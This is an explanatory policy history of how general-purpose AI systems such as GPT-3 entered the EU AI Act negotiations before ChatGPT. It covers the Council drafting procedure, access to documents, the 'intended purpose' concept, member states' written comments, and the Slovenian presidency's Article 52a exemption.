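# How general-purpose AI entered the EU AI Act negotiations before ChatGPT

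## How EU laws are negotiated and what general-purpose AI was in 2021

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in 2024. The 2021 proposal set obligations for AI systems according to their use. For example, a system for sorting job applicants was "high-risk" because hiring was on a list of sensitive areas, and its provider would have had to meet a long set of requirements. A provider is the person or company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The proposal had no rules for systems without a fixed use. The 2024 law has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind used in chatbots.

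The EU's rules on general-purpose AI began in drafts that national officials discussed in Brussels a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The officials used the term "general purpose AI systems" for systems that perform generally applicable functions, such as translation or question answering, and that can be used in many contexts.

### Who writes an EU law

With few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The proposal then goes to the Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. According to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, each can amend the proposal, and it becomes law only if both agree on the same text. They usually reach agreement in trilogues, which are informal meetings of Parliament, Council and Commission. Each institution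 must then formally approve the result. Before trilogues begin, the Council can adopt a "general approach", a political position that gives Parliament an idea of what the governments want.

Working parties of national officials do most of the Council's drafting, going through each proposal article by article. The telecommunications working party, WP TELECOM, handled the AI Act. Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, sits above the working parties. It takes the politically difficult questions and prepares the ministers' meetings. Member states take turns chairing this work for six months each, a role called the presidency. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021, France in the first half of 2022 and Czechia in the second half of 2022.

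The chair has a good deal of power because the chair drafts the compromise texts. According to the Council of the EU's (2018) handbook for incoming presidencies, the chair asks delegations for written comments, talks to them singly or in groups between meetings, and then circulates a compromise text that should be based on those comments "in an objective manner". The working party takes no votes, though the chair may hold an informal poll. When the chair thinks the officials have settled what they can, the text goes up to Coreper. The handbook also warns that chairs who present their own government's views seriously damage their authority.

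However, French officials may not have written "the French text" alone. According to the same handbook, the Council's permanent secretariat helps work out both the substance and the wording of presidency compromises, and presidencies usually draft compromises for Coreper in liaison with the Commission. A clause in a presidency draft may therefore have started in a ministry in Paris, in another capital, in the secretariat or in the Commission, and readers cannot tell which from the draft itself.

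The AI Act more or less followed this method. The Slovenian presidency's progress report of 22 November is titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021), because Council papers on a bill tend to carry the bill's own title. Slovenia reported that the working party met eight times between July and mid-November 2021, and that the Commission presented the whole proposal at those meetings. Slovenia also asked for written comments on the first 29 articles, received them from 18 member states, and drafted a partial compromise.

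That compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) of 29 November, was on the working party's agenda the next day. The handbook's norm is a week's notice, since delegations can rarely take a position on a paper they have only just received. France gave little more time for its own draft on general-purpose systems, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). The draft was dated Friday 13 May 2022, and the working party discussed it on Tuesday 17 May, as the Brussels news service Agence Europe reported. On 16 May, the French presidency finished a progress report for ambassadors and ministers, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which already listed the revised general-purpose provisions among its achievements.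 So these texts were a presidency's opening offer, based on what the drafters thought the other governments might accept, and are not evidence that those governments had agreed.

### Which papers the public can read

The Commission's proposal was public from the start, and the Council's general approach is also public, but the documents produced between the two are less consistently so. In *Legislative transparency approach* (Council of the EU, 2019), the Council's secretariat proposed to the ambassadors a list of legislative documents to make public. The list includes working-party agendas, as well as progress reports once they have gone to ambassadors or ministers, unless a delegation successfully objects at the ambassadors' stage. It leaves out Presidency compromise texts at working-party level and member states' written comments.

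Those papers normally carry the marking LIMITE, which means that recipients should keep them inside the Council. Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into the Council's openness in March 2017. Her staff inspected the files of three laws in January 2018 and found that the secretariat applied the marking more or less automatically. Yet the Council granted 84% of the requests made in 2015 for LIMITE papers on laws still under negotiation. For the EU's data protection law, it fully released 310 of 321 restricted documents during the talks. O'Reilly's other complaint matters more for a history of the AI Act, because it concerned the secretariat's failure to record consistently which government had taken which position. The papers often referred only to "delegations". She called both the automatic marking and the incomplete records maladministration.

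A later court ruling also favoured disclosure, but it came too late to affect the drafting in question. On 25 January 2023, seven weeks after the Council had settled its position on the AI Act, the EU's General Court annulled the Council's refusal to release working-group papers on company accounts, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Council must grant access to documents* (2023). The court held that governments expect the positions they take in such groups to change, so disclosure does not by itself harm their cooperation. But it also rejected an unconditional right to legislative papers. In October 2025, the same court let the Council keep papers off its website even after releasing them to an applicant, as Agence Europe reported in *EU General Court upholds Council's decision not to publish directly legislative documents*.

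The AI Act papers became public in several ways. Statewatch (2022), a civil-liberties organisation, published the French presidency's draft on high-risk systems online about two weeks after its date. Open Future, a think tank, hosts the French presidency's text on general-purpose systems. On 25 January 2022, the Council released part of the main table of comments from autumn 2021, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Council of the EU, 2021). The table covers seventeen governments, and the word DELETED replaces some passages, including one directly after Czechia's general remarks. The Austrian Parliament's register entry, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), shows that there is a second table, with comments from Hungary and Ireland and more from France. Together the tables name nineteen governments, although Slovenia counted eighteen.

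Germany is in neither. It is also missing from the next big table, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) of 11 February, which gathers comments from 21 states on the rest of the proposal and which the digital-rights network EDRi has put online. Germany's comments on a Czech draft are in a separate paper from that September, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), on a law firm's website. Such gaps don't show that a government was silent, because it may have spoken at a meeting, telephoned the chair or sent a paper that nobody has released.

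This limits what anyone can know about influence. The drafts show when the wording changed, and the surviving written comments show what governments asked for on paper. Oral exchanges in the working party, private talks with the chair and suggestions from Commission staff left far less of a record. If a lobbyist asked for a rule in March and the rule appeared in May, the papers can show that order of events but may not show whether a government had wanted the same rule all along.

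### What officials could have seen

The best-known general-purpose system of the period was GPT-3, a language model from the San Francisco company OpenAI. Tom Brown and his OpenAI colleagues described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* in May 2020. GPT-3 had learned from a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next, and it had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Unusually, a user could state a task in ordinary words, add a few worked examples, and get a usable attempt without any retraining. The same model translated, answered questions, summarised and wrote passable news articles. It also made up facts, became incoherent over long passages and reproduced prejudices from its training text.

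OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sent text to OpenAI's computers and got text back, while the model stayed with OpenAI. By March 2021, a month before the Commission's proposal, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications using the API. These were other companies' products, and their users may well not have known that they relied on GPT-3.

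In August 2021, more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford University, gave the broader class a name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. One of their worries was what they called homogenisation, where many products rely on the same few models and a defect in one model passes into every product built on it. The paper came out four months after the Commission's proposal and three months before the Slovenian draft.

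OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, an image generator that makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022, but at first gave access only to people on a waiting list. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and anyone with a suitable computer could download and run it. Slovenia and France had finished drafting by then, so only the Czech presidency wrote its texts after image generators came into general use.

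Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the Slovenian recital (an explanatory paragraph in front of the articles), which gives as examples image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. Cloud companies had already been selling speech recognition and translation for years. Another recital in the Council of the EU's Slovenian draft used the phrase "generative AI systems", with text, video and images as examples, a year before ChatGPT. The French drafters wrote of pre-trained models and fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower job. The drafters clearly knew that one model could be adapted to many uses, but their examples do not show that they expected a single product to perform nearly all of the listed functions for the general public.

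### One model behind many products

The AI Act took its regulatory structure from EU product safety law, which covers products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius quote the premise of that law, that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and is therefore "best placed" to check that the product conforms. This makes sense for a lift, because the firm that builds it knows how it was made and that people will ride in it.

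A small company might build a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a language model it rents through an API. Hiring is on the high-risk list, and the tool carries the small company's name, so the small company is the provider. It has to produce technical documentation, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius summarise as covering where the training data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what part pre-trained models played. Product safety law is based on the assumption that one firm has this knowledge, but here it is split between two. The company that trained the model has most of the information required, and the small company may have no way to get it. The model's developer did not build it to rank job applicants and may not know that anyone is using it that way.

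The duties could fall on the downstream company, since it chose the risky use and it alone can judge the setting. It is fair to hold that company responsible for its choice, but it has the least access to the model, and the developer would have little reason to help it comply. The duties could instead fall on the developer, who can fix a defect once for everybody but would have to assess risks across hundreds of uses, most of them harmless and some that nobody has thought of yet. The two firms could also settle the matter by contract. Belgium raised this option in its written comments of autumn 2021, when it asked who should be responsible for reducing a risk, and it saw a danger that contracts would shift all responsibility onto the user. The Council of the EU later released part of the table containing these comments.

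Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that a vendor could try to evade the proposal's ban on manipulative systems by selling a general-purpose system and leaving the customer to configure it. On the ban on social scoring, they expected vendors to blame users for bad outcomes and users to reply that the score had never decided anything on its own, leaving nobody clearly liable. The Slovenian presidency considered the developer's position in its progress report, which the Council of the EU received in November 2021. It described general-purpose technology that ends up inside another system while its provider has little or no influence over whether that system complies. The two descriptions are compatible, but the risk of evasion is a reason to give developers duties, while their lack of influence is a reason to protect them from having to answer for other people's products.

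### The drafts in order

The texts that matter are these:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission's proposal, COM(2021) 206, with no rules on general-purpose systems.
- 29 November 2021: Slovenia's partial compromise, document 14278/21, which exempts them.
- 13 May 2022: France's text, 9029/22, which drops the exemption and puts duties on their providers.
- Summer 2022: Czechia's text, 11124/22, with comments due by 2 September, which keeps the duties but leaves their application to a later implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation by the Commission.
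- 25 November 2022: the final Council text, 14954/22, which ministers adopted as their general approach on 6 December.
- 14 June 2023: the Parliament's text, with rules on foundation models.
- 2024: the final law, with its chapter on general-purpose AI models.

*AI Act Synopsis* (Smiljanic and Block, 2023) sets the Commission, Council and Parliament versions side by side and dates all three. The Council's text is dated five days before ChatGPT's release, but its substance is older. The Czech presidency had sent out what it regarded as the final version by mid-November 2022, and the ambassadors were due to consider it on 18 November (Europe.Table, *AI Act*, 2022).

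Over thirteen months, the drafts went from not mentioning general-purpose AI to exempting it, and then to imposing duties on it. The Czech presidency kept those duties but postponed their application. Several parties had reason to want at least one of these changes and may have influenced the text: advocates such as the Future of Life Institute, a US-founded non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI; technology companies; the governments in the working party; and the Commission's own officials.

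## April 2021: a Commission proposal built on intended purpose

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had no article on general-purpose systems, but its bans applied in principle to GPT-3, which met the proposal's definition of an AI system. GPT-3 fell outside the chapter on high-risk systems, which held nearly all of the obligations, because of one defined term, "intended purpose".

### The definition of AI and the tiers of risk

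Under Article 3, an AI system was software that used at least one technique listed in an annex and could generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) reproduces the annex, which listed machine learning, logic-based methods such as expert systems, and statistical methods. GPT-3 was built with machine learning and generated text, so it met the definition. Article 2 covered anyone who placed a system on the EU market, wherever they were based, so OpenAI's location in San Francisco did not exempt it.

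The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), a summary from the day the proposal was published, describes the aim as addressing "risks of specific uses of AI" and sorts those uses into four levels. Article 5 of the proposal banned a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and the use of subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a harmful way. High-risk systems could be sold if they met a set of requirements and passed a conformity assessment, a check of their compliance. Some other systems had only a disclosure duty, and the rest were covered by voluntary codes of conduct.

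Article 52 contained the disclosure duties, which applied whether or not a system was high-risk. If a provider intended its system to interact with people, it had to make sure they knew they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious. A company or authority that used AI to make a deepfake, meaning image, audio or video content that falsely appears authentic, had to disclose that the content was artificial, with exceptions for law enforcement and free expression. The deepfake rule did not cover text, which was all that GPT-3 produced, so a publisher could have run GPT-3 articles under human names without breaching Article 52. The rule on interaction was more relevant to GPT-3, but it too depended on what the provider intended. A company selling a customer-service chatbot obviously intended it to talk to people, but it is less clear that OpenAI intended this for GPT-3, which its customers'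 software accessed through an API.

### How intended purpose decided what was high-risk

Article 3 defined intended purpose as the use the provider intended for the system, including the "specific context and conditions of use", as described in the provider's instructions for use, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. Providers therefore largely determined the purpose of their products by how they described them. A cautious manual alone was not enough to limit that purpose, because advertising claims also counted.

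Article 6 classed AI systems as high-risk by two routes. The first covered AI that was a safety component of a product, or was itself the product, where EU law already required an outside body to check it, as with products such as lifts and medical devices. The second was Annex III, which listed uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment (including hiring), essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and the courts. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the statement of reasons at the front of the proposal, explained that the classification followed intended purpose, as in existing product safety law, and did not depend only on the function a system performs.

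For example, a product that ranks texts by how well they match a description is minimal-risk if its provider sells it for sorting recipes, but high-risk if the provider sells it for sorting job applicants. GPT-3 could do both, but OpenAI offered it for text tasks in general, without specifying a use from Annex III, so it was not high-risk under the proposal.

A foreseeable use could not make a system high-risk under the proposal, even if somebody was bound to use GPT-3 for hiring sooner or later. The proposal had a term for something like this, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning a use outside the intended purpose that predictable human behaviour may bring about. But the term mattered only for systems that were already high-risk, whose providers had to consider such misuse when managing risks.

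The Commission couldn't easily have corrected this later. Article 7 allowed it to extend Annex III without a new law, but only to systems that were intended for use in one of the eight listed areas and were at least as dangerous as those already on the list. The first criterion for judging that danger was also intended purpose. The Commission could have added a new kind of hiring tool, but not large language models as a class.

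The requirements for high-risk systems also presupposed a purpose, so adding "general-purpose systems" to Annex III would not have worked well. Article 9 required tests suited to the intended purpose, Article 10 required data that took account of the setting in which the provider meant the system to work, and Article 15 required a level of accuracy appropriate for its purpose. An engineer can test whether a CV-screening tool is accurate enough for hiring, but cannot judge whether GPT-3 is accurate enough until someone names a task. To cover general-purpose systems, legislators would have had to rewrite the requirements or specify which uses a developer must assume.

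The definition can also be read more broadly. If OpenAI's sales material invited customers to use GPT-3 for any text task, then hiring was arguably one of the uses OpenAI intended, and GPT-3 was high-risk. I think the words "specific context" count against this reading, since an invitation to do anything specifies no context. But nothing in the text ruled it out, and a court might have accepted it if OpenAI had advertised a recruitment firm among its customers. The Council of the EU's Slovenian draft of November 2021 dealt with general-purpose systems expressly, which suggests that officials did not consider the point settled.

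### The provider's duties and Article 28

The proposal placed most of the high-risk duties on providers. Providers would have to run a quality management system, write the technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment before sale, attach the CE mark that shows compliance with EU product rules, and correct or withdraw any system that did not comply. They would also have to register Annex III systems in a public EU database. Except for biometric identification systems, they would assess these systems themselves, through a procedure called internal control.

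Under Article 28, a distributor, importer, user or other third party became a provider if it sold a high-risk system under its own name, changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modified one. In the last two cases, the original provider no longer counted as a provider under the regulation.

This works well for finished products. Suppose a company sells a system for grading school examinations, which is a high-risk use, and a customer turns it into a tool for choosing employees. The customer becomes the provider and has to comply in place of the original company, which never proposed this use.

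However, the rule on changed purposes covered only changes to "a high-risk AI system". Read literally, it did not apply when a company gave a high-risk purpose to a system outside that class, for example by using a general-purpose system in hiring.

### A CV-screening tool built on GPT-3

Suppose a ten-person firm sells employers a tool for screening CVs. The tool sends each CV to GPT-3 through the API, along with the job description and a few CVs the firm has scored as examples. GPT-3 returns a score and a one-sentence explanation. A hospital subscribes to the tool to shortlist nurses.

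The firm is the provider from the start, so Article 28 is not needed, and its advertising shows that the system is for hiring. The firm can fulfil many of the duties. It can test the tool on CVs, state the accuracy in the instructions, compare the scores of men and women, keep logs, and design a screen that lets a recruiter overrule the score.

The data requirements would be harder to meet. Article 10 required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and required providers to examine it for possible biases. The firm could not examine the text that GPT-3 learned from, because it has never seen it. Article 10 applied to any high-risk system that made use of model training, as this tool plainly does, even if the firm might argue that the article covered only data it had used itself, such as its scored examples. The technical documentation would also lack information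 about GPT-3's training data.

OpenAI could also change the model behind the API, which might suddenly shift the tool's scores. The proposal treated a change after sale that affected a system's compliance as a substantial modification, which required a new conformity assessment. The firm could therefore need a new assessment because of a change it had not made and might not have noticed.

Under the proposal, the hospital is a "user", an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. It must follow the firm's instructions, monitor how the tool works, make sure any input data it controls is relevant, and keep the logs it has. If there is a serious incident, it must stop using the tool and tell the firm. Article 52 does not protect the nurses, because the tool neither interacts with them nor detects their emotions, though data protection law may give them rights.

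OpenAI has no obligations under the high-risk chapter. The closest thing to a duty is recital 60, which says that suppliers of software, data and "pre-trained models" should cooperate "as appropriate" with providers. Recitals explain a law but do not themselves impose obligations, and no article makes this one binding. It is also unclear whether OpenAI is the supplier of a component to the firm or the provider of a separate AI system that is not high-risk. Either way, the firm has to get any information about GPT-3's training data by contract, and a firm of ten people has little bargaining power.

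Suppose instead that the hospital cancels its subscription, opens an account with OpenAI and has an administrator paste CVs into GPT-3. There may then be no provider. OpenAI does not intend GPT-3 for hiring, and the hospital has not changed the purpose of a high-risk system, since GPT-3 was never high-risk. One could say that the hospital has developed a new AI system for its own use by writing instructions and adding worked examples, which would make it a provider with the full set of duties. But if writing instructions does not count as development, there is no provider and no high-risk system, although the nurses face the same risk as before. The proposal did not settle which reading is right.

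### Why the Commission regulated uses

The Commission had chosen its approach before GPT-3 existed as a product. Its White Paper of February 2020, which Boine and Rolnick quote, proposed to judge an AI application by whether both the sector and the intended use involved significant risks. The public consultation on that paper ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 only that June. A list of high-risk uses had a good deal of political support. According to the Commission, the consultation drew 1,215 contributions, and most respondents preferred risk-based rules to blanket regulation of all AI. In October 2020 the heads of state and government asked for a clear determination of which AI applications were high-risk.

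The Commission's impact assessment, as summarised in the memorandum, compared options ranging from a voluntary labelling scheme to mandatory requirements for all AI systems, regardless of risk. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest, arguing that this would minimise compliance costs and target the systems likely to violate safety or fundamental rights. Of these options, only requirements for all systems would clearly have bound OpenAI as the developer of GPT-3, and they would also have bound the makers of spam filters and video games. The Council later discussed separate duties for developers of general-purpose systems, but none of these options included them.

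The Commission had little time to add to its proposal. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, gave a negative opinion on the proposal's assessment after a meeting in December 2020. It approved a revised version on 21 March 2021, a month before the Commission published the proposal.

I think the case for regulating uses is strong, and it doesn't depend on timing. The harm a language model does depends on how people use it. A bad summary of a film is a nuisance, but a nurse could miss out on a job because of a bad summary of her career. Rules about uses don't affect the many developers whose products aren't used in sensitive areas. They also last longer, because hiring will still be a sensitive area after engineers have replaced today's models. And a regulator can test a product against a specific claim about its purpose.

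The main weakness is that a provider partly controls its own stated intention. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius made this point in 2021 about the ban on manipulative systems, which also depended on intention. They argued that few vendors would admit to wanting to manipulate anyone, and that sellers of digital products already disguise their real market, for example by selling stalking software as a way for parents to track children. They also considered a system that classifies people, for instance by emotion, while another company uses the classification to do harm. They thought the proposal did not adequately address this problem. Both arguments concern the bans, but they apply at least as well to the high-risk rules, because those rules relied even more heavily on intended purpose.

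Boine and Rolnick offer a less flattering explanation of the Commission's choice, path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions constrained later ones. In their account, the public idea of AI in the late 2010s came from statistical tools such as COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Such tools have a clear use, so the concept of "intended purpose" suited them. The Commission kept the White Paper's approach even though GPT-3 had come out ten months before the proposal.

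This is plausible, but most of the evidence is circumstantial. They also make an important chronological error, dating the first provisions on general-purpose systems to after ChatGPT, a year too late. A May 2021 talk by Gabriele Mazzini, one of the proposal's drafters in the Commission's digital department, modestly supports their account. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite it for the Commission's illustrations of the bans: an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers working longer than is safe, and a talking doll that encourages a child to do dangerous things. Each is a system built to do one job, but a speaker explaining a new law will naturally pick simple examples.

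The industry lobbying over general-purpose systems that Schyns (2023) describes can't explain why the proposal left them out, because it came later, once the Council had taken up the subject. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Schyns recounts that technology companies also lobbied the Commission during the original drafting, but at that stage they wanted providers to assess their own high-risk systems.

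### Oversight or design

The most direct evidence of the Commission's reasoning is in Council minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through freedom of information requests. According to Schyns, they show that the Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated". Schyns gives no date for the remark. The report reproduces minutes of 17 May 2022 next to a passage on how governments reacted to the French draft, but these may be a different document. The remark probably dates from after April 2021, because the Council had no proposal to discuss before then. If so, it shows how officials defended the omission, which may differ from their reasoning when they drafted the text. The Commission changed its position in 2022 and supported a definition.

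Still, the remark fits the proposal closely. The Commission tied the high-risk class to intended purpose, gave its reasons, and rejected the option of regulating all AI systems. Recital 60 mentions pre-trained models, so the drafters also knew that companies build on other companies' models. GPT-3 was therefore left outside the high-risk rules by design, at least in the sense that this followed from a principle the Commission had openly stated.

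The drafters seem not to have thought through the consequences for everyone else. The memorandum does not discuss systems without a fixed purpose, and the recitals use the words "general purpose" only in a passage on social scoring. Article 10 made downstream companies answerable for data that only their model suppliers had, but the drafters addressed the suppliers' cooperation only in a recital. Article 28 covered high-risk systems that acquire a new purpose, but not ordinary systems that acquire a high-risk one. These apparent oversights undermine the Commission's own defence, because a law that regulates only high-risk uses needs someone to answer for each of them, and it is not clear that anyone would answer for the hospital with its own OpenAI account.

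## Summer to November 2021: the consultation and the Slovenian exemption

In the summer of 2021, the Commission invited the public to comment on its proposal. It had already adopted the text, so the comments could mainly influence what the Parliament and the Council did with it. Two groups of commenters used GPT-3 to show what the proposal had missed. By the end of November, the Slovenian presidency had written the first rules on general-purpose systems, which exempted the developers.

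### The August submissions

Six researchers, most of them at the University of Cambridge, asked in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021) who would have to comply when one company builds on another's system. Their examples of increasingly general systems were GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several games without being given the rules. They expected other companies to adapt such systems, for instance by fine-tuning a language model for legal or medical decisions. The proposal did not make clear whether the original developer or the second company had to meet the high-risk requirements, which they thought could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to work out how to regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems before those systems dominated the market.

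The researchers, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, asked only for uses to be covered and did not say which company should carry the duties. A rule that put all the duties on the downstream company would have met their request as worded. Another of their recommendations could have reached developers directly. They wanted the Commission to be able to add high-risk systems outside the eight areas of Annex III, including systems that could do substantial harm to society while barely harming any one person. Their example was a digital assistant that promotes certain products or ideologies to its users. With that power, the Commission could have listed AI assistants as a class.

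The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) came out on 4 August, six days before the Cambridge group published its submission. Mark Brakel sent FLI's comments to the Commission's consultation (*Brakel2021FLIPosition*). FLI's three main recommendations were that the law should account for the full and future risks of AI, protect fundamental rights better and boost AI innovation in Europe (*FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*). FLI illustrated the first with GPT-3, which often wrote sentences linking Muslims to shootings, bombs and murder. A downstream company can try to filter such sentences out of its own product, but the association comes from the model, so other products built on GPT-3 may well have the same problem. The example therefore supports covering models like GPT-3 in the Act, and it is a fairly good argument for placing duties on their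 developers.

Business groups emphasised other issues. DOT Europe (2021), a trade association of internet companies, asked in the summary of its 8 September position paper for clearer definitions, workable rules on training data and a procedure for changing the high-risk list. The European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a joint statement by seven national AI associations, began by calling the definition of AI too broad. One of the seven, AI4SI, was from Slovenia, whose government was by then chairing the Council's talks.

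CIPL, a business-funded think tank on data policy, came closer to the subject on 29 July, when it objected that the proposal defined "provider" too broadly (CIPL, 2021). Many organisations contribute to a finished AI product, in what officials and lobbyists call the AI value chain, and CIPL argued that not all of them could or should have the same obligations. This argument would suit a model developer that wants to leave compliance to its customers as well as a ten-person firm that wants its supplier to do some of the work. The division of duties CIPL asked for could therefore have led to either covering or exempting model developers.

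### The Council's autumn

The working party had begun discussing the proposal between April and June 2021 under Portugal's presidency, which preceded Slovenia's. According to the Council of the EU's progress report of November, Slovenia then held eight meetings and five online workshops, where experts from the capitals could ask detailed questions about the articles under discussion. A sixth workshop, on 30 September, covered policing and justice.

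On 15 October, the telecommunications ministers met by video for half a day to discuss only the AI Act. They supported a single law for all sectors, but asked for more work on its scope, its definitions, the technical feasibility of the high-risk requirements and the burden on small companies. The presidency's account of the meeting does not mention general-purpose systems, so there is no sign that ministers asked for the new article. However, their request for more work on scope and definitions was broad enough to cover it.

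The presidency had meanwhile asked governments for written comments on Articles 1 to 29 and four annexes by 26 October. The progress report dates this request to 5 October, while the Council of the EU's compromise text of 29 November dates it to 12 October, so governments had two or three weeks to respond. In the Council's main table of comments, Slovakia complained that it had no time to draft amendments, and the Netherlands asked the presidency to put thoroughness before speed.

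The Council of the EU's secretariat circulated Slovakia's comments on 3 November, and Portugal's followed in a separate Council paper on 8 November. The main table is dated 18 November, and the progress report describing a new article on general-purpose systems came four days later. The presidency therefore either wrote the article within four weeks of the deadline or had started before the comments came in.

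The presidency counted replies from eighteen governments. Several observed that providers would carry most of the obligations, even though many companies contribute to an AI system and the boundaries between their roles are often unclear. The presidency concluded that it "may be relevant to re-evaluate" who was responsible for what. It listed this as an outstanding issue for later talks, although its draft already contained an answer for general-purpose systems.

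### What governments asked for

Most of the early comments were about matters other than general-purpose AI. Many governments thought the definition of AI was too broad, and Austria warned that it would cover almost any modern software. In its comments of 3 November, circulated by the Council of the EU, Denmark wanted to settle the scope and the definition first. But at least three governments wrote directly about general-purpose systems, and they wanted different things.

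Spain proposed defining general-purpose AI systems as those "designed for solving miscellaneous problems", such as recognising text or speech or detecting images, with their intended purpose settled when somebody deployed them. It also wanted to exclude them, along with open-source systems, from the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, arguing that nobody could anticipate every misuse of a model that "a myriad of providers" would use. This limited exemption would have spared developers from having to predict misuse, but would not have taken general-purpose systems out of the law entirely.

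Slovakia doubted that "intended purpose" was the right concept. It wrote that the provider could not always specify a purpose, because sometimes only the user further down the chain could do so. It thought the law might need new forms of shared liability. It also asked that the text say so clearly if the law was meant to exclude open-source libraries and "general purpose" software because nobody could define their intended purpose.

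The wording of that request suggests that someone had already offered this explanation, perhaps at a meeting or workshop. The Commission's officials are the most likely source, since they had presented the proposal article by article. The explanation also fits the Commission's remark about regulating only high-risk use, which appears in the minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. But this inference rests on a conditional sentence, and Slovakia may have been guessing at the Commission's intentions.

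Estonia, by contrast, wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems. It pointed out that some new systems had many potential purposes, and gave the example of GPT-3, which it attributed to Microsoft, an investor in its developer, OpenAI. It asked the presidency to replace "intended purpose" with "foreseeable use", or at least to make sure that the law covered multiple purposes. Estonia argued that a product should not cause harm in any reasonably foreseeable use, whatever its original purpose. Under that rule GPT-3 might well have been high-risk, because it was foreseeable that employers would use it to read CVs.

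Other governments raised the same problem indirectly. Portugal observed that an AI system almost never has a single developer, because people build on each other's work, often through open-source repositories. It asked for a more detailed list of roles, so that small contributors would not face the same duties as everyone else. Its language is close to CIPL's, so business arguments may have reached the Portuguese government. France feared that the definition of "provider" might cover open-source development.

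Finland pointed out that the same image recognition technology could identify members of an ethnic minority or help a car tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag. It wanted the law to state that harmless uses were not high-risk just because they shared components with dangerous ones. In the Council of the EU's second table of comments, Ireland suggested treating AI as a specific capability of a generic system.

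The presidency's text most resembles the Spanish and Slovak comments. Spain wanted a system's purpose to be settled at deployment, and under Article 52a, whoever gives a general-purpose system a regulated purpose becomes its provider. Slovakia wanted any exclusion written into the law, and the presidency's text includes one. Both governments' comments also mentioned open source, as does the new article. The presidency turned down Estonia's proposal.

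### Recital 70a and Article 52a

The compromise text was unfinished because the presidency had revised Articles 1 to 7 but had no time for Articles 8 to 22, which contained the requirements for high-risk systems and many of the provider's duties. The presidency still added a new title for general-purpose systems much later in the law, with a single article, 52a, and presented it as a consequence of its changes to the first seven articles. This suggests that the drafters saw general-purpose AI as a question of scope, which they had to settle before they could revise the law's requirements.

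Recital 70a gives the reasoning. It aims to clarify the role of people who help develop AI systems without being providers. It states that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose within the meaning of the law, and that selling or using one therefore should not "as such" trigger any obligation.

Article 52a turned this into four rules:

1. Placing a general-purpose system on the market, putting it into service or using it does not "by themselves only" bring the system under the law.
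2. Anyone who sells such a system under their own name for a purpose that the law regulates, or uses it for one, counts as the provider.
3. The same applies to anyone who builds a general-purpose system into a product with a regulated purpose, whether or not they modify it.
4. All of this holds whether or not the system is open source.

The draft law mentioned general-purpose systems for the first time in order to exempt them. The exemption ended when someone gave the system a regulated purpose, and that person then took on the provider's duties.

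The exemption in the first paragraph was broader than the recital's reasoning justified. The lack of an intended purpose is a good reason to leave a system out of the high-risk class, because that class depends on purpose. But the exemption covered the whole law, including the bans and the disclosure duties. *Proposed EU AI Act* (Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues, 2022) noted that the prohibited practices, unlike the uses in Annex III, did not depend on an intended purpose. The lack of one therefore does not justify an exemption from the bans.

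Article 52a also made it easier to evade the ban on manipulative systems in the way Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had described. A vendor who left the configuration to the customer could cite the article's first paragraph and argue that the second made the customer responsible. A regulator could reply that a system built to manipulate people is more than a general-purpose system, but that reply would depend entirely on the words "by themselves only".

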